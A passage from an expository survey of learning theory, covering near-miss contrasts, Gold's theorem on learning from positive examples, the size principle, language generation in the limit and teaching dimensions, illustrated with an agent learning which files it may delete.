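| Threshold | order log(1/ε) | order log(1/ε) | 1 |
| Box with k measurements | order k log(1/ε) | at most order log(k/ε) | 2 |
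| "And" rule that never requires a "no", m features | m | order log m | 1 |

When the concept is a threshold, a contrast that is merely close doesn't help the learner substantially more than yes-or-no answers do. The learner finds the threshold in one question only because it knows that no closer contrast exists.

A contrast chosen without regard to closeness helps even less. If all instances count as equally far apart, a learner given such contrasts needs at most two fewer questions than a learner that can ask yes-or-no questions and request positive or negative examples.

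### When even the closest contrast doesn't help

For some concepts, the learner makes almost no progress even though every contrast is a perfect near miss, with just one difference. One example is a light with m switches, some of which are disconnected. The light is on whenever an odd number of the connected switches are up. The learner wants to know which switches are connected.

If the concept is a parity function, flipping any connected switch changes the light, so the closest contrast to every arrangement is one flip away. But the reply may flip the same connected switch every time, in which case the learner discovers that this switch matters and gets no help with the others. Mansouri and colleagues prove that the learner then needs at least m − 1 questions, compared with m if it receives no contrasts.

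Decision lists can be far worse. A decision list is a series of tests in which the first test that applies determines the answer. Suppose an agent follows this list:

1. If the file is in the trash, delete it.
2. Otherwise, if the file is locked, keep it.
3. Otherwise, delete it only if its other features match one particular combination.

The agent knows the first two steps but not the combination. If it asks about an unlocked file outside the trash that has the wrong combination, the answer is "keep it", and the closest contrast can be the same file in the trash. From that contrast, the agent learns only that trash files may be deleted, which it already knew. So it can eliminate at most one combination per question. With m yes-or-no features in total, there are 2^(m−2) combinations, and in the worst case the agent needs 2^(m−2) − 1 questions. For 20 features, that is 262,143.

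When this list is written as single-feature tests, its answer changes twice, from "delete" to "keep" and back to "delete". Lists whose answer changes at most once are the "and" and "or" rules from before, which take only two questions. With a second change, the number of questions becomes exponential.

Part of the problem is the distance measure, which counts the features that differ. Mansouri and colleagues show that adding one feature can greatly increase the number of questions needed to learn a concept that previously took one. If a "yes" for the new feature reverses every label, flipping that feature always produces a closest contrast, and the learner again needs m questions.

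A better measure of the distance between two instances can sometimes help. For rules that join several lists of required features with "or", one such measure is the share of surviving hypotheses that label the two instances differently. If this distance is recalculated after every question, the learner needs at most one question per list. But the teacher has to keep track of every hypothesis the learner still considers possible, much as Winston's teacher did.

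### What the learner assumes about the teacher

All these savings depend on the learner knowing how the teacher chose the contrast. Mansouri and colleagues say that this assumption is often too strong in practice. The lower bounds for parity functions and decision lists still hold without it, since a learner that knows less about the teacher can't do better.

The assumption is realistic when the same people design both sides. In one method for writing software automatically, one program proposes code and another checks it against a specification. If the code is wrong, the checker returns an input that makes it fail. If the first program is designed to rely on the checker always returning the smallest such input, it can also rule out other candidate code that would have failed on a smaller input.

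At its extreme, such an arrangement turns the contrast into a code for the concept. Mansouri and colleagues prove that if the instances and the possible concepts each form an endless list, the two sides can agree on a way of choosing contrasts that identifies any concept after one question. The contrast need not resemble the instance the learner asked about.

People who give agents examples rarely follow a fixed procedure. Suppose the agent considers both "and" rules and "or" rules, and asks about `cache.tmp`. The user approves deleting it and, when asked for a contrast, mentions `budget.xls` because they are worried about losing it. The budget differs from `cache.tmp` in all four features. If the agent assumed that the budget was the closest file it had to keep, it would conclude that it may delete anything that is temporary, old, owned by the user or backed up, and it would delete both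 the thesis and the colleague's file. If it used only the two labels, it would still be unsure about both files and could ask.

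## What positive examples alone can and cannot settle

Many learners receive no contrasts or refusals. Young children hear mostly correct sentences, and an agent learning from recordings of a careful employee sees only deletions that were fine. Such examples can't contradict a rule that is too broad, but the learner can still guess the narrowest rule that fits them. This worked in the folder example after two approvals. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theory of when a strategy can succeed with such examples, and proved that for many simple collections of concepts, no strategy can.

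### Gold's theorem

Gold's concepts are *languages*, meaning sets of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the names of the files an agent may delete. The learner has a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, and one of them is the target. It receives an endless sequence of strings and guesses a language after each one. The learner *identifies the target in the limit* if every guess after some point is correct, though it is never told when it has reached that point.

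Gold compared two kinds of input. An *informant* contains every possible string, labeled as inside or outside the target language. A *text* contains only strings from the target language, in any order, with each appearing at least once.

With an informant, a learner can identify every *countable* class, meaning any class whose members fit in a numbered list. It guesses the first language in the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language ahead of the target mislabels at least one string, and the learner drops it when that string arrives. Only finitely many languages stand ahead of the target, so the learner reaches the target after a finite time and stays there. (A learner that has to be a computer program can do a little less. According to Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Gold showed that a program can identify the "primitive recursive" languages,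 which include all the usual kinds of formal grammar, but not every language whose membership a program can decide.)

A learner that tries candidate languages in order and sees only positive examples gets stuck if it reaches a language broader than the target, because no string from the target will contradict it. A different order might avoid this, but for some classes of languages no order or other method works. The standard example is the class that contains every finite language and one infinite language.

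Suppose the user allows the agent to delete either files on a finite list of names or files with any name, and the agent sees only names it may delete. A hostile teacher can defeat any method the agent uses to guess which names are allowed. The teacher repeats `a.tmp` until the agent guesses that it is the only name on the list, then adds `b.tmp` and repeats both names until the agent guesses the list of two. The teacher continues this way through all possible names.

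If at some stage the agent never makes the expected guess, the teacher stays at that stage forever, and the agent fails to identify a finite list. If the agent makes the expected guess at every stage, every possible name eventually appears, so the target is the infinite language. But the agent keeps going back to guessing a finite list, so it never settles on the right answer.

Without the infinite language, the agent would have no difficulty, because it could always guess exactly the names it had seen. Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the languages relate to each other, not from how complicated any of them is. The proof needs only an endless chain of languages, each containing the one before, plus a language containing exactly the strings found in the chain. The regular languages, which the simplest kind of formal grammar produces, include such a chain. The proof applies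 to every possible learner, including one with a perfect memory or a preference for simple rules.

### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a class of languages from a text exactly when every language L in the class has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale is a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L.

Once the learner has seen all of T, it can safely guess L. If L is wrong, the target is another language that contains T. That language isn't a proper subset of L, so it includes a string outside L, and the learner will discover its mistake when that string arrives. Gold's infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of file names is itself a language in the class.

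Each of the folder's 81 rules has a tell-tale of at most two files. `cache.tmp` and `export.tmp` share only two features, being temporary and being owned by the user, so any rule that covers both files also covers everything the intended rule covers. Together they are a tell-tale for that rule. `cache.tmp` and `budget.xls` differ in all four features, so they are a tell-tale for "delete everything".

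Every finite class meets Angluin's condition, but there may be no number of examples that guarantees the learner is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give the example of two languages, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. The learner can guess "even length" until it sees a string of odd length. This strategy identifies either language in the limit, but a teacher with the broader one in mind can show a million even-length strings before an odd one.

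### Missing negative evidence in children's language

Gold's theorem interested psychologists because children seemed to be learning from a text. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970), in *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech*, studied how parents responded to young children's speech. The parents' approval depended mainly on whether a sentence was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. A parent might accept "He a girl" about a girl and object to a grammatical sentence that was false.

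The linguist C. L. Baker described a particularly awkward case in 1979. English speakers can give a book to the library or give the library a book. They can also donate a book to the library, but they don't "donate the library a book". A child who hears "give", "send" and "show" in both patterns could reasonably conclude that "donate" allows both. No correct sentence would contradict this, yet most children grow up to find "donate the library a book" odd. The agent that has to rule out "delete anything temporary" from approvals alone faces the same problem.

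Some people have cited Gold's theorem as evidence that children must be born with knowledge that rules out the broader languages. Johnson argues that the theorem can't support this conclusion. Gold requires the learner to succeed on every possible text, including one from a teacher who watches its guesses in order to mislead it, whereas children only have to cope with ordinary conversation. But Gold also allows the learner unlimited time, while children manage within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate that Johnson quotes. Children may also end up with a language that is very similar to their parents' rather than identical. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that has never caused problems for people using calculators.

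I think this is right about the theorem, but it leaves Baker's problem standing, since that problem doesn't depend on a hostile teacher.

Marcus (1993) and Chouinard and Clark (2003) disagreed about whether parents solve it for the child.

Several studies before Marcus's *Negative Evidence in Language Acquisition* found that parents reply somewhat differently to ungrammatical sentences, for instance by repeating them word for word less often. Marcus calculated that a child would have to say the same wrong sentence at least 85 times to be reasonably certain from the replies that it was wrong, so the difference was too slight to be of much use.

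Chouinard and Clark, in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence*, followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often restated a child's faulty sentence in correct form, and did so more often than they repeated a correct one. The children often took up the correction in their next turn. If a child says "donate the library a book" and a parent replies "yes, let's donate a book to the library", the child has a wrong sentence next to a right one with the same meaning, which is very close to a near miss. But parents don't label it as one, and they also rephrase correct sentences, so the child has to recognize which replies are corrections. Parents also don't correct sentences the child never says.

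### The size principle

Children may also learn from what they don't hear. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that a child predicts what adults will say and treats a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it. Johnson points out that this can't help in Gold's setting, because the theorem covers every learner, but that in ordinary life it could stop a child from settling on too broad a language.

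Bayesian models of learning make this idea precise. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these examples if the hypothesis were true. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, consider a learner who assumes that someone draws the examples at random from the concept itself. If a hypothesis h covers |h| instances, each of them then has a probability of 1/|h|, and n examples that all fit h have the likelihood

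(1/|h|)^n.

A hypothesis has zero likelihood if any example doesn't fit it. Under the *size principle*, smaller hypotheses that fit all the examples have a higher likelihood than larger ones, and their advantage grows with every example.

Suppose the folder holds one file of each of the 16 possible kinds. "Temporary and owned by the user" covers 4 of them, and "temporary" covers 8. Every approval that fits both rules therefore favours the narrower one by 2 to 1, and five such approvals together favour it by 32 to 1. Here are the four rules that fit `cache.tmp` and `export.tmp`, with their probabilities if all rules start out equally likely and three further approvals rule out none of them.

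| Rule | Files covered | After 2 approvals | After 5 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary and owned by the user | 4 | 64% | 94% |
| Temporary | 8 | 16% | 3% |
| Owned by the user | 8 | 16% | 3% |
| Everything | 16 | 4% | 0.1% |

The probability that the agent is allowed to delete the thesis falls from 20 percent after two approvals to 3 percent after five. Approvals alone never bring it to zero, but a single refusal to let the agent delete the thesis would.

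The same reasoning applies to "donate". If speakers who could use both patterns chose each half the time, the chance of hearing the verb with "to" twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. A child who has heard the verb only twice has much weaker evidence.

Evidence builds up more slowly when the excluded cases are rarer. Suppose the user owns 99 of every 100 temporary files in a larger folder. The two rules cover almost the same files, so each approval favours the narrower one by only 100 to 99. The agent would need 345 approvals to reach 32 to 1. The size principle therefore helps least when near misses are rare, which is also when the user is least likely to notice that the agent has the wrong rule.

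### When demonstrations are not random draws

The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If the agent picks a file and asks whether it may delete it, a "yes" is certain under every rule that covers the file, however broad the rule is. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this *weak sampling*, in contrast to *strong sampling*, which draws examples from the concept. Under weak sampling, each of the four rules in the table would still have a probability of 25 percent after five approvals, and the probability that the agent may delete the thesis would still be 50 percent.

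Recorded demonstrations often fit neither description. If an employee's account cannot access colleagues' files, the recordings will never show the employee deleting them, whether or not the employer would allow it. Demonstrations also come in batches. If an employee sorts a folder by owner and deletes 200 of their own temporary files, all 200 deletions follow from one decision. A learner that treated them as independent draws would favour "temporary and owned by the user" over "temporary" by 2^200 to 1. A teacher who chooses examples to make the concept clear also breaks the assumption, but usually in a way that helps the learner.

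These mistakes push the learner towards rules that are too narrow. In the folder, that leads to clutter, but an agent learning which security warnings to pass on would miss some that mattered.

People's inferences seem to depend on their assumptions about how the examples were chosen. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) found that the effect of extra examples on how far people generalize varies with these assumptions.

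Random examples don't remove Gold's difficulty by themselves, either. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) note in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that their impossibility results, which build on Gold's, also hold for examples drawn from a probability distribution. The size principle helps because the learner also assumes which distribution goes with each hypothesis.

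### Producing new examples without knowing the rule

Gold's learner has to name the concept, but an agent may only need to act within it. So Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the goal. After seeing some finite part of a text, their learner must always produce a string that belongs to the target and hasn't appeared yet. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable class of infinite languages, including the many classes that no learner can identify from a text.

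Suppose an agent may delete log files up to some cutoff date, or else may delete all of them, and that the possible dates run on for ever in both directions. The agent sees only approved files. It can't identify the rule, because "no cutoff" has no tell-tale. Any finite set of approved files also fits a cutoff at the date of the newest one. But the agent can safely delete any file older than that, without ever finding out where the cutoff is. (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, give a mirror image of this example with whole numbers.)

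The general algorithm goes through the candidate languages in order, looking for those that fit the examples and are subsets of every earlier language that also fits. It produces its next string from the last such language it finds. After a finite time, the target is one of these languages and any later ones are subsets of it, so the algorithm's strings are correct even if it has picked the wrong language. Since a program can't compare two infinite languages in full, the algorithm compares them on a finite set of strings that it keeps enlarging.

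The algorithm may generate strings from ever smaller parts of the target. An agent that tidied a folder this way would eventually stop deleting the wrong files, but it could leave nearly all the clutter in place. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner can generate the whole target only for classes that it could also identify. No learner can do this for the regular languages, even if it is allowed to miss finitely many strings.

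Covering a fixed share of the target is easier. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that produces at least half of the target, measured by density, for every countable class. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the examples may make up the other half and the learner isn't allowed to repeat them.

None of this limits how many examples the learner will need. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (2026) finds that the number is infeasibly large even for regular and context-free languages. A guarantee that the agent will eventually stop making mistakes, with no known date, does little to protect the files a user has in the folder now.

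### Checking for mistakes

Karbasi and colleagues study how to check a language model's output for *hallucinations*, false statements that the model presents as fact. The target is the set of true statements. A detector sees examples from the target and can test, for any statement, whether the model would produce it. The detector must eventually decide correctly whether everything the model can produce lies inside the target.

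From positive examples alone, a detector can tell whether a model produces outputs outside the target language for exactly those classes of languages that a learner can identify. A detector that has identified the target can look for outputs that fall outside it. Conversely, a learner can identify the target by running a detector on each candidate language as if that language were the model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of the target, and the detector flags those that contain anything outside it. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests.

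(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, but this appears to be a slip. Any of these languages that contains 6 also contains every multiple of 6, so the number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The class is identifiable, and detection is possible.)

Labelled negative examples make hallucination detection possible for every countable class. A simple detector that uses none of the positive examples is enough. It reports a hallucination exactly when the model would produce a statement labelled false. It never raises a false alarm, and it catches any falsehood the model would produce once that falsehood appears with its label.

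Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. But the proof assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label. Until the relevant one appears, the detector will continue to find no errors.

### Wanted and forbidden at the same time

A user often has two concepts in mind, the runs that would do the job and the runs that are forbidden. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models these as a target language K and a harmful language H, which may overlap. The learner receives examples from both, each labelled with the language it came from. It must eventually produce only new strings that are in K and outside H, or report that it can't if only finitely many strings are in K and outside H.

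Examples from H help less than an informant's negative labels do, because an example from K is only provisionally good. The same string may turn up later as an example from H. Similarly, a recording of a run that did the job doesn't establish that the user would permit that run.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that this task is at least as hard as identifying a language from positive examples, which Gold showed to be impossible in general. If a learner could always do the task, one could compare any two candidate languages by presenting the first as wanted and the second as forbidden. If the learner produced a string from the first that was outside the second, the first could not be a subset of the second. One could then use these comparisons to rank narrower candidates ahead of broader ones and identify the target by guessing the first that fits the examples.

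The task becomes possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner can then combine a narrow reading of what the user wants with the broadest reading of what is forbidden and still have strings left to generate. Without that guarantee, combining these readings may leave nothing, even though safe options exist. The task is also possible if K and H share only finitely many strings. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a very broad definition of harm can make safe generation intractable, while a narrow one makes it achievable. However, they allow any collection of harmful languages, and many real prohibitions are much simpler, such as a ban on every string that contains a certain word.

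### Pairs with a hidden negative

Sometimes a learner knows that one of two instances is positive and the other negative, but not which is which. For example, a user might go through a folder two files at a time and tell the agent only that one file in each pair can be deleted and the other must be kept. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that receives only such pairs, in which every positive instance eventually appears. The contrasts in Mansouri and colleagues' work were more informative because the learner knew which label belonged to which instance.

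Hiding the labels can make an easy problem impossible. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete either all files whose names start with A or all files whose names start with B, but doesn't know which. One file labeled as approved would tell it. But if it sees only unlabeled pairs, each with one A file and one B file, every pair fits both rules equally well, so the agent can't identify the correct rule no matter how many pairs it sees.

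Pairs sometimes allow a learner to identify a class that it couldn't identify from positive examples alone, but only if the data may contain errors. Suppose the agent may delete every file except one, and has to find out which file that is. If the positive examples are all correct, it can do this by guessing the first file on its list that hasn't appeared. If they may include a single mistake, no method works, because a sequence that shows every file could then occur whichever file is protected, with that file as the mistake.

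With pairs, every correct pair must include the protected file, because each pair needs one file that has to stay, so any pair without it is a mistake. For each file, the agent can count the pairs that leave it out. The protected file's count stops growing after the last mistake, while every other file's count grows forever. If the agent always guesses the file with the lowest count, it will eventually settle on the protected file, as long as the number of mistakes is finite.

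## How many examples a cooperative teacher needs

A user who knows the rule and wants the agent to learn it can pick the files that teach it fastest. Two pairs of computer scientists independently asked how many examples such a teacher needs: Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*.

A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of labelled examples that rules out every hypothesis except that concept. The *teaching dimension* of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a hypothesis space is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it. A teaching set works for any learner that never holds a hypothesis contradicting an example, so the teacher, unlike Winston's, doesn't have to know how the learner chooses among hypotheses.

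### Counting for the folder

The agent learned the concept "temporary and owned by the user" from a teaching set of four files, and three examples would not have been enough. `cache.tmp` and `export.tmp` were approved, while `team.tmp` and `thesis.doc` were refused.

The user needs both refusals, because every requirement takes its own near miss, a file that fails that requirement and meets all the others.

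The approved files show the agent which features don't matter. If they are all old, the agent can't exclude a rule that requires old files, and the same problem arises if they are all recent. The user therefore has to approve at least two files. Two are always enough, because the second can differ from the first in every irrelevant feature, as `export.tmp` does from `cache.tmp`.

Goldman and Kearns prove that a rule with r required features out of n takes r + 2 examples. If the rule requires all n features, it has no irrelevant features to reverse, so one approval is enough and the total is n + 1. Here are the figures for the folder's 81 rules.

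| Required features | Rules of this kind | Approvals | Near misses | Smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The teaching dimension of the whole space is therefore 5. It grows slowly as the number of features rises. With 40 features there are 3^40 rules, but a user who cares about only two features still needs four examples. These can be hard to find because the two approved files must differ in all 38 irrelevant features, and a real folder may not contain such a pair.

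A teacher needs fewer examples when the agent has background knowledge. If the agent knows that the rule never requires a "no", approving `export.tmp` alone shows that neither age nor backups matter, so three examples are enough.

Rules with "or" are also teachable. Suppose the user means "temporary files, or anything with a backup", and the agent knows that the rule has two alternatives and never requires a "no". Goldman and Kearns teach each alternative separately. The user approves a file whose only "yes" is for being temporary, approves another whose only "yes" is for having a backup, and refuses the budget, which has no "yes". Their method depends on the agent knowing how many alternatives there are, because otherwise "or anything old that the user owns" could be a third. Here the user can rule out any such addition by refusing an old document of their own with no backup, instead of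 the budget. With more alternatives, the number of refusals needed to rule out every addition can grow very quickly.

For a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each of k measurements, the number is 2 + 2k. If the agent may delete files within certain limits of size and age, the user approves the files at two opposite corners and refuses a file just outside each of the four limits. That makes six examples. (The learner that received closest contrasts needed only two questions, because it also knew that no closer contrast existed.)

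Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard. Each example eliminates some of the wrong hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. Shinohara and Miyano show that this problem is NP-complete. As a shortcut, the teacher can repeatedly choose the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong hypotheses. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

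### The cost of teaching "nothing"

Suppose a folder holds 1,000 files and the agent has been told that it may delete at most one of them. If it may delete one, the user can teach the rule by approving that deletion. But if it may delete none, the user has to refuse all 1,000 deletions, because each refusal eliminates only the rule that permits deleting that file.

No hypothesis space of this size can require more examples, since a teacher needs at most one example to rule out each wrong hypothesis. The reverse case, where the agent may delete every file except perhaps one protected file, requires just as many. The user has to approve every file to teach the agent that none is protected.

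Shinohara and Miyano use a similar space to show that a concept can be easy to learn and hard to teach. Their instances are strings of 0s and 1s. One concept contains only the empty string, and every other concept contains the empty string and one more. If strings can be up to 20 characters long, a teacher needs 2,097,150 negative examples to teach the concept that contains only the empty string, one for each other string. A learner that sees random examples does well after far fewer, because it only has to be right most of the time. It will soon see the concept's second string if that string comes up often, and missing a string that rarely comes up causes few errors.

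Goldman and Kearns prove that if teaching a space of concepts needs as many examples as its size allows, removing a single concept leaves a space in which one example is enough to teach any concept. They suggest that a teacher could first teach an easy concept and then list the instances on which the intended one differs. In the folder example, the user would tell the agent that it may delete only `draft.txt`, and then that it may not delete `draft.txt` either. A person could follow that, but a learner that takes both labels literally would find no hypothesis that fits.

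### When the learner reasons about the teacher

In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011), Zilles, Lange and colleagues argue that the teaching dimension leaves out part of what cooperation means. A helpful user who wanted the agent to delete one file would have approved that file, so if the user refuses a file instead, the agent can conclude that it may delete nothing.

Their *subset teaching* model makes this reasoning precise. The teacher may shorten a concept's teaching set to any part of it that isn't also part of another concept's teaching set. In the folder of 1,000 files, only "nothing" has a teaching set that includes refusals, so one refusal is now enough to identify it.

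They also propose *recursive teaching*, which works by sorting the concepts into layers:

1. Find the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, record those sets, and remove the concepts.
2. Work out new teaching sets for the concepts that are left, which now have fewer rivals.
3. Repeat until no concepts remain.

The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest set recorded along the way. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, work through the case in which at most one instance is positive. The concepts with one positive instance go first, and each needs one example. That leaves only the concept "nothing", which needs no examples because there are no other concepts left to rule out. For the folder, the dimension falls from 1,000 to 1.

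The layers correspond to the learner's order of preference. Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, describes an equivalent model in which the learner adopts its most preferred concept among those that fit the examples. Until the user approves a file for deletion, the agent assumes that it may delete nothing.

Recursive teaching also removes the need for near misses in the original folder. "Delete everything" is the easiest of the 81 rules, so it is taught first, using two approvals, and then ruled out. A rule with one requirement then no longer needs a near miss, because the only broader rule is gone. The same happens at each later layer, so every rule takes at most two approvals.

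The agent prefers the narrowest rule that fits, as the cautious agent did earlier, but now it has a reason. A user who meant "anything temporary" would have approved two temporary files with different owners. Zilles and colleagues show that two examples are also enough under subset teaching, however many features there are. When a list of requirements describes the *protected* files instead, two refusals are enough.

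The agent's default assumption depends on the hypothesis space. If the only possibilities are that it may delete every file or every file but one, recursive teaching makes "every file" the default, and an agent that has seen no refusals will delete all 1,000 files. This is correct if the user has considered every file, but if they were interrupted before reaching the one they wanted to keep, the agent will delete that file too.

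In subset teaching, ruling out a possibility in advance can make teaching harder. Suppose the agent may delete either one or two of five files. To teach it that it may delete only file A, the user has to refuse the other four. If "none" is also possible, those four refusals fit both "only A" and "none", so the full teaching set must also include an approval of A. The user then needs only two examples, approving A and refusing any one other file, because no other concept's teaching set contains both.

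### Codes and clashes

A teacher and a learner who can rely on conventions could also agree on a code, numbering the rules and the files so that file 37 stands for rule 37. The teacher could then teach any rule with one example, and the example's label would be irrelevant. Researchers call this *collusion*. The original teaching dimension excludes it by requiring the examples to work for every learner that chooses a rule consistent with the labels.

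Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a looser test in 1996. The learner must still arrive at the same concept when any other correctly labelled examples are added to the teacher's. The numbering code fails this test because extra examples would scramble the message.

Zilles and colleagues give a small case in which subset teaching also fails. In terms of files, suppose there are three logs, one small, one medium and one large, and the agent may delete those above some size. The possible rules let it delete all three, the medium and large logs, only the large log, or none. Suppose the user teaches "medium and large" by refusing deletion of the small log, and "only large" by approving deletion of the large log. An agent that receives both examples can't tell which of these two rules the user means, because both fit and it has the full teaching set for each.

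The two teaching sets clash. A teaching scheme is *non-clashing* if, for any two concepts, at least one of them contradicts an example in their combined teaching sets. The user can repair the scheme by teaching "medium and large" with approval to delete the medium log, which "only large" would forbid. The medium log is a near hit, the smallest file that the agent may delete.

The *non-clashing teaching dimension* is the number of examples that the hardest concept needs under the best such scheme. Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney report in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2026) that no other model that passes the 1996 test needs fewer examples, provided the teacher presents them all at once.

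Non-clashing teaching sometimes needs fewer examples than recursive teaching. For example, an agent might be allowed to delete only file A, only file B, both or neither. To teach the agent which of these is true, recursive teaching needs two examples and the following non-clashing scheme needs one.

| What the agent may delete | The user's one example |
|---|---|
| Neither | B refused |
| Only A | A approved |
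| Only B | A refused |
| Both | B approved |

If the user also labels the other file, only one rule fits, so the scheme passes the test. But it still looks a lot like a code, because approving A means that B must be kept, while approving B means that A may be removed too. An agent could hardly guess this unless it had agreed on it with the user beforehand.

### Chosen examples and random ones

The number of random examples a learner needs depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is 4 for the folder's 81 rules. It is 1 for the folder in which the agent may delete at most one of 1,000 files, because the rules can label any single file either way but none permits deleting two. The original teaching dimension of that folder is 1,000, so the two measures can differ greatly.

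The recursive teaching dimension stays closer to the VC dimension. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, prove that for a VC dimension of d it is at most

39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

Moran and colleagues' earlier bound grew exponentially with d and slowly with the number of hypotheses. The quadratic bound is still loose. For d = 2 it allows 150 examples, while a separate argument from 2016 gives 6, and the hardest known spaces need 3. Manfred Warmuth found the smallest of these spaces, which proves that the recursive teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension. The highest known ratio between them is 5/3. Simon calls it an open question whether some fixed multiple of d examples is always enough.

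A stronger conjecture for non-clashing teaching is that its dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, call this a fundamental open question. They confirm the conjecture for concepts that each consist of a point and its immediate neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples are always enough to teach such a concept, but a teacher who may use only positive examples sometimes needs four.

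In their example of the latter, a central point is linked to four others that form a ring around it. The central point's concept contains all five points, and each ring point's concept contains every point except the one opposite. With only positive examples, the teacher has to show all four ring points to teach the central concept, because each one rules out only one other concept. With negative examples, the teacher can identify each ring point's concept by giving the opposite point as a negative example, and the central concept needs no examples.

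### Where people start

The teaching dimension suggests that a person teaching a simple cutoff should show one example on each side, both as close to the cutoff as possible. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) tested whether people do this by asking 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand.

Each participant first arranged photographs of 31 objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. The photographs at the two ends always showed a building and a toothbrush, and these stayed on the table. The participant then taught the robot by holding up other photographs, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing, which the participants didn't know.

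Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object, but none started at the boundary. They used about eight cards on average, although two would have marked the cutoff.

Khan and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups, mostly with a simple rule based on the labels of their cards. Fourteen started with clear cases on both sides and worked towards the boundary, another fourteen moved along the scale from one end to the other, and the remaining three used only positive examples. All three were among the 16 people who were allowed to explain their choices in ordinary language, while the other 15 were allowed to say only "graspable" or "not graspable". Khan and colleagues suggest that these three thought their explanations made negative examples unnecessary. That is plausible, but all three would fall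 in the larger group by chance about one time in eight.

Starting with clear cases makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A mug and a sofa differ in graspability, but also in colour, price and softness. Khan and colleagues model a learner that picks one feature and a cutoff on it at random from all those that fit the examples so far. The correct cutoff is halfway along the relevant feature, which runs from 0 to 1. If the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b, the learner's expected error is

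[(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)],

where c is the total difference between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. A learner that has picked an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time. One that has picked the right feature is wrong only about cases between its cutoff and the correct one.

Two examples right at the boundary have almost the same value on the relevant feature, so nearly every explanation that fits them involves an irrelevant feature. Moving the examples apart makes the learner more likely to pick the right feature but makes its cutoff less accurate. The expected errors below assume that the two examples differ by a third of the range on each irrelevant feature, the average for random pairs.

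| Irrelevant features | Both examples at the boundary | Examples at the two extremes | Best distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 50% | 44% | 0.88 |

With ten irrelevant features, a learner shown clear cases does only slightly better than a coin toss, so the teacher still has to show more examples. But the same learner would learn nothing about which feature matters from a pair of examples at the boundary.

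This doesn't contradict the case for near misses. `team.tmp` was informative because it matched `cache.tmp` in everything except its owner, which makes c zero. Two photographs from the middle of the ruler are close in graspability but may differ in everything else. A teacher should use examples near the boundary if they can hold the other features fixed, and otherwise begin with clear cases.

### Teachers and learners who model each other

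Recursive teaching assumes that the teacher always follows the agreed scheme. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, allow for a teacher who tends to choose helpful examples. In their model, the more strongly an example would lead the learner to the right concept, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The learner takes this into account when updating its beliefs. Because each side's behaviour depends on the other's, the model calculates them in turn until neither changes.

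This is *pedagogical sampling*. It goes further than the size principle, which treats the examples as random draws from the concept.

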